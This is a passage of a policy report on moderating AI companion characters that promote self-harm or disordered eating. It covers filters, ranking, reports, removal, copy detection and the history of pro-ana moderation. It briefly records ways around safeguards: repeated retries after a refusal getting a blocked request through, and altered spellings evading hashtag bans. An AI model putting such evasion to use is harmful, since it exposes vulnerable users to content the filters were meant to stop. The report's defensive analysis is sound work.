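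The participants did not reject filters altogether. One supported intervention in cases of suicide but objected to guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another thought the filters were too weak, having found that pressing the retry button several times could get a refused request through and that the service blocked less afterwards. Platforms can reduce this problem by treating repeated retries after a refusal as a warning sign.

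These interviews are good evidence of how an intervention can feel, but not of how often users react this way or whether a filter that annoyed someone kept them safer. Eom and colleagues recruited adults from Reddit groups devoted to AI companionship, so they probably missed people who had stopped using companions after serious harm.

Some practices that companies reported to eSafety resemble those the participants disliked. When Character.AI filtered a reply, it showed a pop-up warning the user to follow its rules. If Bram wrote something harmful to Jo, Jo would receive the warning. Chai's substitute model generated replies telling users that their message was inappropriate, which could discourage someone who had just mentioned self-harm for the first time.

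Companies and regulators also disagree about how to handle fiction. Chai said it avoids sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, because it considers the technique unsuitable for stories. A funeral scene, for example, is full of negative feeling but puts nobody in danger. Chai instead uses a classifier to detect the user's intention. eSafety acknowledges that some sentiment analysis is poor at identifying intent, but argues that suitably trained language models can interpret context and detect when a conversation turns towards self-harm. None of the four companies used sentiment analysis at the time, although Character.AI said it was developing a system.

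Much of the conflict between safety and storytelling comes from using one response for every level of risk. A small helpline notice barely interrupts a story, so a platform can show it even when it is unsure whether a message, such as a grieving knight's speech, is fiction. Blocking a user's message is more disruptive and may silence someone who needs to talk, so it should be rare. When the problem is the model's reply, the platform can have the model write another before the user sees anything. In the new reply, the character could tell the user he is worried about her while staying in character, so that the story can continue.

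If Jo makes clear that she is in immediate danger, the platform should end the role-play and direct her to help in plain, kind language. Some users will dislike that too, but the participant who worried about companions losing their personality still accepted intervention when suicide was involved.

### Using filter hits to review a character

Blocking a reply protects only the user in that conversation, and the filter may miss a harmful reply from the same character to someone else. A platform could reduce this risk by recording which characters trigger its filters most often and sending those characters to human reviewers.

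A platform could compare characters more fairly by looking only at chats in which the user raised food or self-harm, and measuring how often it had to block the character's replies. Raw totals of filter triggers would be misleading, because a popular character will trigger more filters than a little-used one even if nearly all its replies are fine. Support characters like Theo, the older brother who has recovered from an eating disorder, also attract more users who mention these subjects.

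Suppose the platform normally blocks a reply in 10% of chats where users mention not eating. A support character has had 200 such chats with different users, and the platform blocked a reply in 70 of them, or 35%. That is far above the expected 20, so a moderator should read the character's definition and test it. Another character, Bram, has had 20 such chats, and the platform blocked a reply in three of them, or 15%. Chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time, so there is no reason to single him out.

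Counting users rather than blocked replies would also make it harder for one hostile person to get a rival's character removed by repeatedly provoking it. This would work badly for private characters, which have only one user, so the platform would need a separate rule for repeated blocks in one person's chats. If a moderator found nothing wrong with a character's record, the next step would be to examine the model.

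None of the four companies described a system like this in the answers eSafety published. Character.AI tracked how often its classifiers filtered content, and Chai tracked how often users had conversations on prohibited topics, but neither said that it used these figures to find particular characters. Nomi saved details of some harmful image prompts for later safety testing. Chai came closest by removing characters from its public feed and default search results when its classifiers flagged them as inappropriate for children. It did not say whether those classifiers examined a character's record, its conversations or both.

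## Ranking, search and recommendation

A character can harm only the people who find it, and the platform controls most of the ways to find one. The platform can therefore limit a character's audience without deleting the character, by keeping it out of search results, feeds and other recommendations. Search and recommendation systems can also give a harmful character a bigger audience.

### How users find characters

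New users usually start from the default listing, the page of characters a platform shows when someone opens it. Wei and colleagues report that most platforms first ask which gender of character a user wants to see and whether to hide adult content. Profiles show how many chats or messages each character has had, so users can see which characters are already popular.

Users can search for characters or browse by tag. JanitorAI has over 1.4 million public characters, according to its *FAQ*. Users can block tags to keep matching characters out of their search results and trending lists. Some creators also hide their characters from new accounts, usually for up to 30 days, according to JanitorAI's *Missing Bots From Search Results* (2025), so a reporter searching from a new account will miss those characters.

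Character.AI also has a social feed where users post character cards, videos and excerpts from their chats, and readers can continue the conversation, according to Tom's Guide's *Character.AI just launched an AI-powered social feed*. An excerpt may contain harmful text that appears nowhere in the character's record, so the platform needs to check the post too.

Other recommendations depend on who the user knows. Cantina, a smaller character platform, lists the characters most popular among a user's friends (*Discover*). This is harmless for most topics, but it could spread a pro-ana character through a group of friends who all have eating disorders.

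Platforms can also contact people who have left the site. Blake and colleagues report that Character.AI sends users emails from new characters to get them to try more of its library. These users haven't searched for anything, so the platform alone is responsible for which character they hear from.

Anyone with a link can open an unlisted character, and some of these characters may once have been easier to find than their creators expected. Kieserman and colleagues began their collection from Character.AI's site map, a list of pages of the kind that search engines use, and 2,889 of the characters they retrieved from it were unlisted. Some creators may have unlisted their characters after the company compiled the site map, which it has since discontinued.

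### What is known about ranking

The largest platforms reveal little about how they rank characters. A Character.AI job advert, *Software Engineer, Applied ML (Discovery, Recommendation & Search)*, mentions machine-learning models for recommendation, ranking and search, so the company probably uses more than a chat count. JanitorAI says it has no obligation to disclose its internal moderation standards, which could include rules for demoting characters.

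Two smaller platforms are more open. Cantina ranks characters by total interactions, by weekly growth and by how often people share them, and its staff also pick some by hand. AI Dungeon, where users publish scenarios for text adventures, once ranked its trending list by play count alone. Spam and clickbait took over, so in December 2025 the company switched to three equally weighted signals, which it sets out in *How does the Trending category work?*:

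- how many different days in a week players return to a scenario
- how long they play on average
- how many of them reach about 40 actions, counting both the player's entries and the AI's

AI Dungeon also lowers the score of scenarios with few players and gives new ones a slight advantage. It says the new system is meant to measure how much people enjoy a scenario. But a person may also come back every day because they are distressed or dependent, and none of the three signals shows whether that is the reason.

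Nobody outside the companies has measured how often characters that promote self-harm or disordered eating appear in recommendation feeds or search results. The closest evidence is the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that popular characters tended to give more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones. The gap was statistically significant on platforms including Character.AI and JanitorAI, and on some platforms it reached about 10 percentage points. This doesn't show that ranking caused the gap, because users may prefer villainous characters.

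Popularity is hard to study from outside the companies. Character.AI does not let users sort characters by popularity, so Wei and colleagues had to rely on the site's own "popular" list. On Talkie, they collected more than 10,000 characters and ranked them by message count. Kieserman and colleagues found that characters on Character.AI's site map had a median of about 20,000 messages, compared with 469 for the others they collected. The company may have listed characters that were already popular, or the listing may have made them popular.

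Researchers could learn more by creating test accounts with different ages and chat histories and recording which characters the platform recommends to each. The most useful comparison would be between an account used to chat about not eating and one used to chat about an unrelated topic, such as clocks.

### How ranking can favour a harmful character

Suppose a platform has only two characters, Bram the Clockmaker and Maren, the running coach who praises users for missing meals. In the first week, it shows each character to 1,000 people. Of these, 200 start a chat with Bram and exchange 20 messages each, for a total of 4,000. Only 50 start a chat with Maren, but they exchange 150 messages each, for a total of 7,500.

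The platform ranks characters by messages, and each week it divides 2,000 recommendations in proportion to the previous week's totals. If people keep behaving the same way, this happens:

| Week | People shown Maren | People shown Bram | New chats with Maren | New chats with Bram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,304 | 696 | 65 | 139 |
| 3 | 1,557 | 443 | 78 | 89 |
| 4 | 1,737 | 263 | 87 | 53 |

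By the fourth week, more people start chats with Maren than with Bram, even though someone who sees Bram is four times as likely to choose him. A few people talked to Maren for a long time, and the ranking system counted that as a sign of quality, so it promoted her without anyone at the platform deciding to.

Counting people instead of messages would fix the problem in this example, since Bram would get 80% of the recommendations in the second week. AI Dungeon's three signals probably would not fix it, because Maren's users stay longer and would easily pass 40 actions. AI Dungeon also gives scenarios with few players a lower score, which might limit how often Maren is recommended at first.

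A platform could also exclude chats in which its filters blocked a harmful reply. If the filters blocked replies in 30 of Maren's 50 chats, the remaining 20 would contribute 3,000 messages, and Bram would rank first. This would work only as well as the filters do, and it could unfairly penalise support characters like Theo, whose users often raise difficult subjects.

The example assumes that a harmful character keeps its users longer than a harmless one. That is plausible for a coach whose users feel compelled to report what they have eaten, but no one has published the data needed to check it. A real feed also ranks thousands of characters, probably using many signals, so the effect could be much weaker or stronger.

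### Search blocks, feed exclusions and labels

The simplest measure is to return no results for certain search terms, as some social networks do with hashtags. This would have made it harder to find the characters that Futurism and Graphika found with ordinary searches. But because it only blocks specific terms, someone could still reach Maren by typing "running coach". It would also hide Theo from a person looking for support with recovery.

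A blocked search is a good moment to offer help, because the user has just said what they are looking for. The platform could show an eating disorder service or a helpline in place of the results. In the answers eSafety published, no company described doing this for searches. Character.AI made referrals based on what people wrote in chats.

Excluding a character from feeds applies to the character itself, regardless of what the user types. The clearest documented case on a companion platform is Chai, which drops characters from its Discovery Feed and default search when its classifiers flag them as inappropriate for children. Chai's published answer to eSafety omits how many characters it dropped, how accurate the classifiers were and how users could still reach those characters.

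The category is also too broad for moderating self-harm. An explicit romance may be acceptable for adults but not for children, while Chai's rules forbid everyone from promoting suicide. If a classifier gives both kinds of character the same flag, one that promotes suicide may only disappear from the feed when it should be removed. Chai would need a second check to tell them apart.

Adult labels have a similar weakness. JanitorAI divides characters into "Limited", meaning suitable for general audiences, and "Limitless". It says Limited characters may include light violence, mild horror and angst but nothing sexual. Maren has no sexual content, so her creator could easily label her Limited unless a moderator noticed her instructions about food. A chatbot's maturity label is also less reliable than a game's because the model writes new text in every chat. In Wei and colleagues' test, characters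 that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of questions about it.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users filter out characters with a high predicted risk, and could also infer users' preferences from their behaviour. They warn that inferring preferences could amplify harmful content. For example, a person who spends hours with a character that coaches disordered eating would seem to want more characters like it. A platform should therefore not treat long chats about self-harm or disordered eating as a sign of preference.

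Services can also undermine their own restrictions. Chub AI told eSafety that it had completely blocked explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. But until it withdrew from Australia that October, it told people there who searched for some companions that the law restricted some content in their country, and asked them to use a VPN, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere.

### A smaller catalogue for minors

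Before Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats, it gave them fewer characters to choose from. According to its terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, it filtered out characters "related to sensitive or mature topics". Its guidelines put the full catalogue at "hundreds of millions" of characters, while researchers cite 10 million to 18 million. The company may be counting private or inactive characters. The guidelines do not give the number that remained for teenagers.

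No outside researcher has measured how well this worked. Futurism's testers reached coach characters in 2024 from an account with its age set to 16, but Character.AI's answers to eSafety cover July to September 2025, and the company may have restricted its catalogue further in between.

Limiting minors to the smaller catalogue also required companies to know who was a minor. None of the four companies eSafety questioned had robust age checks at the time, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could see the full catalogue. In eSafety's survey of Australians aged 10 to 17, 2% had used a companion app intended for adults.

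Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, after announcing the change in October. The company said it was going further than its peers to protect minors (Fortune, 2025). Matt Navarra, a social media expert, told the BBC that the decision amounted to saying "filtered chats aren't enough when the tech's emotional pull is strong" (*Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). Shrinking the catalogue could have removed Maren, but it could not stop an ordinary boyfriend character from supporting a plan to skip meals.

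Character.AI still needs to filter what minors see, even after ending their chats. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, says that under-18s can still see characters' opening messages, some of which contain disturbing scenarios. They could therefore see a coach's insulting greeting. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, says that teenagers can also play Stories, guided narratives with choices for the player, which other users may have written.

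### What the law says about recommendations

The UK has the most specific rules. Under the Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must keep them from seeing content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These services must also consider how their algorithms affect the risk of children seeing harmful content.

Under Ofcom's children's codes, published in April 2025, a service with a medium or high risk of content that promotes self-harm or disordered eating should keep it out of the feeds it recommends to children. This includes content that is probably harmful based on the available evidence, even if a moderator has not yet confirmed it. Services should also direct children to support when they search for this material. Companies can use other methods, but they must show that these meet their duties under the Online Safety Act.

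Ofcom has said that the Act covers chatbots that users make and share, so a platform that children can use should not recommend Maren to them while she waits for review. The codes' rule on recommendations does not cover search results, but the Act's duty to prevent children from seeing the content does.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations. If Character.AI or JanitorAI falls under this rule, it would struggle to justify keeping its ranking secret. In its non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission advises platforms to give more weight to what minors say they want to see than to what their behaviour suggests. A platform that followed this advice would not promote Maren to teenagers just because a few of them had sent her 150 messages.

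California's SB 243 sets rules for conversations but none for which characters a platform recommends.

### When to demote a character and when to remove it

Demotion makes most sense while a platform is unsure whether a character is harmful. In the earlier example of a million new characters, a classifier flagged 20,780, of which 800 were harmful. Keeping all the flagged characters out of feeds until someone had reviewed them would protect most new users, and creators of harmless characters would lose some visibility for a few days. The platform should set a deadline for the review and tell the creator, or a mistaken demotion could last indefinitely without anyone noticing. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give creators reasons for demotion as well as removal.

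It also suits fiction the rules allow but few people want to come across by accident. Ilse, the student hiding an eating disorder, could stay available to adults who search for her by name but be left out of recommendations.

Demotion is too weak a response to a character that clearly promotes self-harm or disordered eating. By the end of the fourth week in the example, about 280 people have started chats with Maren. Removing her from the feed would protect next week's newcomers, but existing users, who may well include the people most at risk, could continue their chats and send the link to friends.

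Demotion can also make a platform look safer than it is. Fewer people would come across Maren and report her, and a journalist who searched for characters like her might find none. If the platform blocks the relevant search terms, a count based on those terms could fall to zero even though every character is still online.

To check whether a demotion worked, the platform can track how many people still chat with the character and how they reach it. If Maren had 90 users a week before the demotion and 70 afterwards, most of her audience did not depend on the feed, and the platform should remove her.

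## Reports, removal and repeat uploads

Filters and classifiers miss some harmful characters, so platforms also depend on users to report them. This works badly for self-harm and disordered eating because the people who spend the most time with a character like Maren, the running coach who praises users for missing meals, are probably the least likely to report her. Removing her may not end the problem, because some users may still be able to chat with her and anyone who has her text can publish it again.

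### From the report button to the decision

What a user can report depends on the platform:

| Platform | The character | A message | The creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| JanitorAI | Yes | Not stated | Planned in October 2025 |

The details for Character.AI come from an eSafety guide republished by St Thomas Belconnen, an Australian school. Chai promises that a character's creator will not learn who reported it, and tells Australians they can take unresolved complaints to eSafety. JanitorAI's *How To Report Content* says moderators review all reports. In October 2025 the site had a report button for characters but not for comments, which users had to report by email or through a support form.

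Whether a user reports a character or a single message affects what a moderator can find out. Suppose the character Bram the Clockmaker tells Jo, who has hardly eaten since yesterday, that he admires her willpower. If Jo reports the character, a moderator may open Bram's record, see only harmless text about clocks and close the case. If she reports the message, the moderator sees the harmful reply but, like a filter, needs the earlier messages to interpret it. With those messages and Bram's full record, the moderator can judge whether the creator, the model or the user led the chat there, and so whether to remove the character or pass the case to the engineers who run the model.

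Companies publish little about what their reviewers see. Character.AI's guidelines mention human review but do not specify which data reviewers can open, according to ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*. ConductAtlas' *User Reporting Mechanism* notes that the company's safety overview links to a separate page on reporting but does not itself give report categories, response times or escalation steps.

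Report forms can also be too narrow. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people who had tried to get platforms to deal with intimate images shared without their consent. They often had to fit complicated harms into a few fixed options, and their reports got inconsistent responses or produced no result. A user whose "virtual boyfriend" talked them out of calling a helpline could have the same trouble with a form that offers only spam, violence and sexual content. In the game Fortnite, players can report AI behaviour separately from human behaviour, under an option called "Conversational AI" (Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*).

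People may stop reporting if they never hear what happened. YouTube lets users check whether a video they reported is still up. It also says that a report does not automatically take a video down, which protects creators from groups that report people they dislike.

### What the report counts mean

eSafety asked four companies how many reports they had confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025, and how many people worked on trust and safety at the end of that period. It did not verify the answers.

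| Company | Confirmed reports about self-harm | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 28 | 6.5 |
| Nomi | 2 | None |
| Chub AI | No figure, as its terms did not mention self-harm | None |

These figures exclude reports that moderators rejected or never read. They also depend on each company's rules and design. Chub AI lacked a relevant rule, so it could not confirm a breach. Nomi's users cannot share their characters, so they have no chance to find and report a stranger's.

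Character.AI's 37 staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The rest were five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety and 16 people in other roles. The company confirmed 5,333 reports of self-harm, pornography and child sexual exploitation in the three months, or about 58 a day. If most reports were valid, 16 moderators could easily handle them. If only one in 20 was valid, they would have to read about 1,160 a day. At five minutes per report, each moderator would spend six hours a day on reports, seven days a week, and have little time left to look for harmful characters that nobody had reported.

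Chai's 6.5 staff included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they spent some of their time on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes how, even at the much larger OpenAI, a tiny group cannot keep up with disturbing ChatGPT conversations.

Most people who get a harmful reply on Character.AI probably don't report it. The 642 confirmed reports came from the whole world, and the service had about 20 million monthly users in late 2024. In eSafety's 2026 survey of Australians aged 10 to 17, 3% of those who had used an AI companion or assistant said it had suggested that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. About 5% of all children that age, or roughly 125,000, had used Character.AI. If the 3% held for them, some 3,750 children in Australia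 alone would have received such a suggestion. The comparison is rough because the survey covered any time in the past and a wider range of harm.

Users who searched for a coach like Maren may not report her because they want her to stay online. They may see her insults as help, or feel ashamed of the chat and not want a stranger to read it. A character posing as a recovery helper may have persuaded them that nobody else understands. People who find Maren by accident are more likely to object, but there may not be many of them.

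If 280 people sought Maren out and one in 1,000 of them would report her, while 20 people found her by accident and one in 20 would, the platform should expect about one report. A mafia boss character with 100,000 users would get 100 reports at the lower rate. A moderator who started with the most-reported characters would review the mafia boss first and might never reach Maren. Sorting reports by the severity of the alleged harm makes more sense, as does treating even one credible report about a coach like Maren as a reason to test her and read her creator's other characters.

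### What removal stops

"Removal" can mean several things, and some of them leave the character running:

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the character from search and feeds | Most new users finding it | Links and existing chats |
| Block new chats | Anyone starting a conversation | Existing chats |
| Stop all replies | Every conversation with that character | Saved chats and copies |
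| Ban the creator | More characters from that account | Characters already online, and new accounts |

The platform builds a new prompt for every message, so it can shut off a character completely by no longer building prompts from its record. Character.AI did not always do this in 2024. In *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*, Dupré found that the company appeared to have cracked down on the word "suicide" in profiles. But Dupré could continue old conversations with some of the suicide-themed characters and start new ones. Profiles that claimed expertise in "crisis intervention" also remained online. The company may have filtered the word out of its listings without switching off the characters.

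A platform that stops all replies must still decide what to do with saved chats. Leaving Maren's messages in a user's history lets the user reread her advice, but deleting them could destroy evidence that the user or their family needs for a complaint. A reasonable default is to hide the chat and provide a copy on request. Chat histories may be kept for a long time in any case. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the Character.AI app and its users' chats.

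### Press enquiries and copyright

Several of the best-known removals came after a journalist contacted the company. Futurism reported that Character.AI took down two pro-ana coaches only after its reporters flagged them, while similar characters stayed up. The company thanked the reporters and said it moderated characters proactively and in response to users' reports. It declined to answer Futurism's questions about suicide-themed characters. More phrases then began to trigger the helpline notice, but all of those characters were still online when the article came out. Character.AI had not replied to Futurism's questions about dozens of self-harm characters by the time that article was published.

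Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls Character.AI's approach "deeply reactive". The examples support that, although reporters could only find characters that were still online, so their articles would not include any that moderators had already removed. The characters they found turned up in simple keyword searches, and some had thousands of chats, so the company had the means and the time to find them first.

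Character.AI acted on a much larger scale over copyright in December 2024, when it deleted a large group of characters based on Warner Bros. Discovery properties, including Harry Potter and Game of Thrones. According to Dupré's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, the company said it acts quickly when someone reports a character for breaching copyright or its own rules. JanitorAI also removes copyrighted material without warning when the owner sends a valid request (JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas*).

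Copyright is easier to enforce in some ways. The owner is a company with lawyers and can supply a list of names, and creators usually put the famous name in the title so fans can find it. A moderator doesn't need to decide what the character is for. By contrast, Maren's record never mentions an eating disorder, so somebody has to read the definition. But this difference doesn't explain why Character.AI left characters online that advertised suicide in their profiles. It could have found those by name too, and the Warner Bros. deletions soon afterward show that it was able to remove characters in bulk.

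### Finding copies

People can upload a removed character again. The creator may have kept the text, and on platforms that display definitions, anyone can copy it. How often this happens is unknown. Some of the pro-ana coaches that Futurism found had similar greetings, but one may have been a copy of another, or different people may have had the same idea.

A platform could compare each new record with the ones it has removed. The simplest way is to turn each text into a short code, called a hash. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a different one. Character.AI told eSafety that it checks uploaded images with PhotoDNA, which recognises known child abuse images even after small alterations. In the published answers, no company described a similar check on the text of removed characters.

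To find near-copies of a text, a computer can split it into overlapping groups of three words. "Maren is a strict running coach who never accepts excuses" contains eight groups, from "Maren is a" to "never accepts excuses". The similarity of two texts is then:

similarity = groups found in both texts ÷ groups found in either text

If a copy changes only the name, to Petra, the two sentences share seven of nine groups, a similarity of 0.78. If it also changes "running" to "swimming", they share only four of 12, a similarity of 0.33. Small edits lower the similarity less in a long definition. The platform can also replace all names with a placeholder before it compares texts.

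This measure can miss a copy inside a longer record. If a new record contains all 1,000 words of Maren's definition and another 1,000 words about her childhood, the similarity is only about 0.5. The platform should therefore also calculate the share of the removed character's groups that appear in the new record, which is 100% here.

Checking 200,000 new characters a day against 10,000 removed ones takes two billion comparisons, but the platform can do this quickly by comparing short fingerprints instead of whole texts. A method called MinHash makes each fingerprint by converting every group in the text into a number, keeping the lowest, and repeating this with, say, 100 different conversion rules. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number under any one rule equals their similarity, so if 78 of the 100 numbers match, the similarity is about 0.78.

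The harder problems concern what a match means:

- A translation or a thorough rewrite shares few groups with the original, and creators who deliberately disguise a character can produce one easily. Software that compares meaning could catch some of these, but it might also confuse Theo, the supportive older brother, with a pro-ana character.
- Many records contain little more than a name and a greeting, which is too little text for a reliable match. Harmless characters also share stock phrases and templates, so the platform should ignore groups that appear in thousands of records.
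- A corrected character looks like a copy. In October 2025, JanitorAI creators could not republish a character after fixing it and had to make a new one, according to JanitorAI's *Why doesn't janitor publicly discuss moderator actions?*. If Maren's creator deleted the lines about food and bodies and submitted the rest, nearly all the text would match.

When a record matches, it is therefore better to hold it for review than to reject it automatically. The moderator should see the passages that originally broke the rules and whether they are still there.

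### Bans and appeals

Character.AI's guidelines allow it to remove content, issue warnings and suspend accounts. In serious cases it may ban people permanently or report them to the police, according to ConductAtlas. Character.AI and Chai both told eSafety that when users reported self-harm images, they removed the images and banned the account. Their published answers do not cover what happens to someone who writes a harmful character without an image of this kind. JanitorAI may close an account without notice, depending on how severe, frequent or deliberate the violations are.

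YouTube's penalties are more predictable. After a warning, the next violation blocks a creator from posting for a week. A second within 90 days blocks posting for two more weeks. After a third, YouTube removes the channel, although it can do so immediately for severe abuse (Google).

Gradual penalties make sense in cases like Maren's because her creator may be ill too. Futurism noticed that many self-harm characters appeared in school scenes, which suggested that young people had made them or were the intended audience. A permanent ban would cut such a creator off from every character they talk to, and they could probably open another account. For a first offence, it would be better to remove the character, explain why and offer a link to support. Bans are more suitable for people who publish the same material again after a warning. Moderators must still remove a banned user's characters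 separately, since the ban may leave them online.

Moderators make mistakes, so creators need a way to appeal. JanitorAI's *My account was banned*, updated in May 2026, tells banned users to send a support ticket with their username or profile link. If the support team rejects the appeal, it will not review the ban again and will close later tickets without a reply. It is less clear whether creators can appeal the removal of a character. In October 2025 JanitorAI said that people could appeal any moderator's decision, but its June 2026 glossary states that "Moderation decisions are final." The company may mean final after an appeal, but a creator who read only the glossary would probably not appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to provide accessible complaint procedures, as ConductAtlas points out.

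### Unexplained removals and lost characters

Creators often complain that they don't know what they did wrong. JanitorAI gives a general reason for a removal but refuses to explain it in detail or debate it. If a character's age is vague or contradictory, for example, the site may remove the character under the alarming label "Minor Content", even if the creator was only careless.

JanitorAI has defended not discussing moderation cases publicly, arguing that a label such as "child exploitation" could follow someone to school or work and provoke harassment, that privacy and defamation law limit what it can disclose, and that answering one angry post would oblige it to answer them all. These are sound reasons for keeping a case out of public view, but they do not justify withholding the details from the creator. JanitorAI listed private messages between moderators and creators among its planned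 improvements. A full explanation could help a determined creator get around the rules, but quoting the offending sentence to a first-time offender carries little risk.

Bulk deletions produce the angriest complaints. Nastia's *Character.AI Bots Deleted in Mass Moderation Wave (February 2026)* quotes a creator who said that copyright purges had repeatedly removed original characters that took days or months to write. Another user lost a whole set of characters within minutes and wrote that they were "VERY INVESTED" in every chat. Nastia appears to be a competitor with an interest in making Character.AI look bad, so its selection of posts does not show how common such mistakes are. The distress is plausible, though, because Dupré also describes users as furious about the Warner Bros. deletions. Character.AI's reply simply confirmed that it had removed a group of characters "flagged as violative".

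A platform should remove a character that encourages someone to starve even if users are attached to it, but their attachment should affect how the platform does so. In the *Beyond Her* experiment, some vulnerable people's depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped chatting with characters, although the study could not show that stopping was the cause. Someone who opens the app and finds Maren gone may be upset, at high risk and likely to look for a replacement straight away. A short notice could tell them that the character broke the rules, that they are not in trouble, and where to find an eating disorder service.

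Character.AI did something similar when users risked losing every character at once. Its bankruptcy announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warned that the company would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid, and linked to support resources for users who needed them.

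## What moderating pro-anorexia communities showed

For more than 20 years, companies have tried to limit pro-ana content by closing websites, blocking search terms, showing helplines and banning forums. Researchers found that word bans did little to stop people who were already involved, and that removals sometimes hurt people who were trying to recover. Some of this applies to a character like Maren, the running coach who praises users for missing meals. But the people in these studies were mostly talking to each other, while Maren's users talk to a model that the platform runs.

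### From websites to feeds

*Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) reports that AOL and Yahoo were the first companies to ban pro-ana websites, in 2001 and 2002, when nearly all of the sites were in English. Similar sites later appeared in Spanish, French, German and Dutch. French and British politicians tried to restrict them in the late 2000s, and in June 2014 a group of Italian MPs proposed fines and prison terms for their authors (Tubaro, 2014, *“Pro” ana?*). One French measure was included in a draft law, but legislators dropped it from the final version after Casilli and Tubaro campaigned against it with support from associations of parents and health professionals, according to CNRS, the French national research centre.

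By then much of the content had moved to social networks. In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an article about Tumblr blogs that urged teenagers to be thin. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) reports that by May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced rules against promoting or glorifying eating disorders. All three began to show support notices on certain searches, and Instagram also blocked the results for some hashtags.

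Reddit, which leaves most moderation to volunteers, banned several eating disorder forums in 2018. TikTok sends people who search for pro-ana terms to mental health resources. Twitter, now X, had a rule against glorifying self-harm but enforced it loosely, according to *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024). The Observer's *‘Worrying lack of moderation’* found seven groups on X that openly shared pro-ana content, with almost 200,000 members in total. All seven started after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

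### Altered hashtags

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied how Instagram users responded to the 2012 bans. Many changed the spelling of a banned hashtag, and the number of spellings grew. Posts under the altered hashtags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

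It is hard to prove from this comparison that banning words "makes it worse", as the headline of that press release also claims, because people who altered a hashtag may already have been more unwell than those who didn't. To show that the ban harmed anyone, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after it. The study is much better evidence that the ban was easy to get around.

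*Visions of recovery*, a study of TikTok, says that altered spellings help pro-ana content escape removal there. But Lerman and colleagues also found some altered eating disorder hashtags on TikTok videos about recovery, whose creators may have been trying to avoid an overzealous filter. If TikTok added every new spelling to its blocklist, it would remove some of those videos too.

*This Post Will Just Get Taken Down* (Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury, 2016) describes a model that predicted which posts Instagram would remove. It used only a post's text and was right 69% of the time. A similar model for Tumblr also used images and reached 89%, according to the review *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning*. The images may have helped, but the models were also for different platforms.

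Even the better model would only have learned to copy a company's past decisions, including its mistakes. Another review, *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, reports that the removed posts were associated with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide, so Instagram's moderators were often deleting posts by people who badly needed help. A platform that only removes such a post misses a chance to offer that person help.

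### Users who avoid hashtags

Gerrard looked for pro-ana content that hashtag bans would miss. On Instagram, Gerrard used a new account to search for people instead of hashtags and found 96 users whose names or profiles contained well-known pro-ana words. Instagram blocked or restricted those words as hashtags but let anyone search for them in profiles. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed eating disorder topics and chose 50 of the blogs that the site then recommended.

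| | Accounts found | Posts examined | Posts with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 96, of which 74 were public | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 50 | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| Total | 146 | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

A hashtag filter could not have caught the other 70% of posts. Gerrard thinks many users left hashtags out to avoid moderators. That is plausible, but some may just not have bothered to add them, and the study has no figure for how often ordinary users do.

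Many users wrote in their profiles that they were not promoting anything. Gerrard reads these disclaimers partly as a message to moderators and partly as a way to reject a stigmatised label. The disclaimers make moderation harder because the same words could be true on one account and a cover for promotion on another. Weight goals are similarly hard to judge because fitness and nutrition accounts list them too.

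The platforms' own recommendations undid much of the effect of their search rules. Gerrard received them without posting anything or liking anyone's posts. When Gerrard followed the topic of bulimia, Tumblr showed a support notice and, directly beneath it, promised to deliver the best posts on the subject. Pinterest sent emails almost daily with more images of thin bodies, and it suggested searches about wanting to die.

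Gerrard concludes that hashtag bans mainly protect people who are curious but not yet involved. Someone who already follows pro-anorexia accounts doesn't need to search, so they don't see the blocked results or the notice that comes with them.

### How websites regrouped

To study what happened to websites under pressure, Casilli and colleagues used software that follows links to map French sites about anorexia and bulimia in March 2010 and again in March 2012. The network grew from 559 sites to 593, but only 296 were in both maps, so nearly half of the original sites had gone and new ones had replaced them.

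The shape of the network changed more than its size. In 2010, some sites in the middle linked the larger clusters, and a health campaign could have used them to reach the rest. By 2012, almost no sites were left in the middle. The surviving sites had many links, but mostly within their own cluster. Casilli and colleagues argue that censorship caused this by pushing bloggers into tighter clusters, where doctors, families and charities would struggle to reach them.

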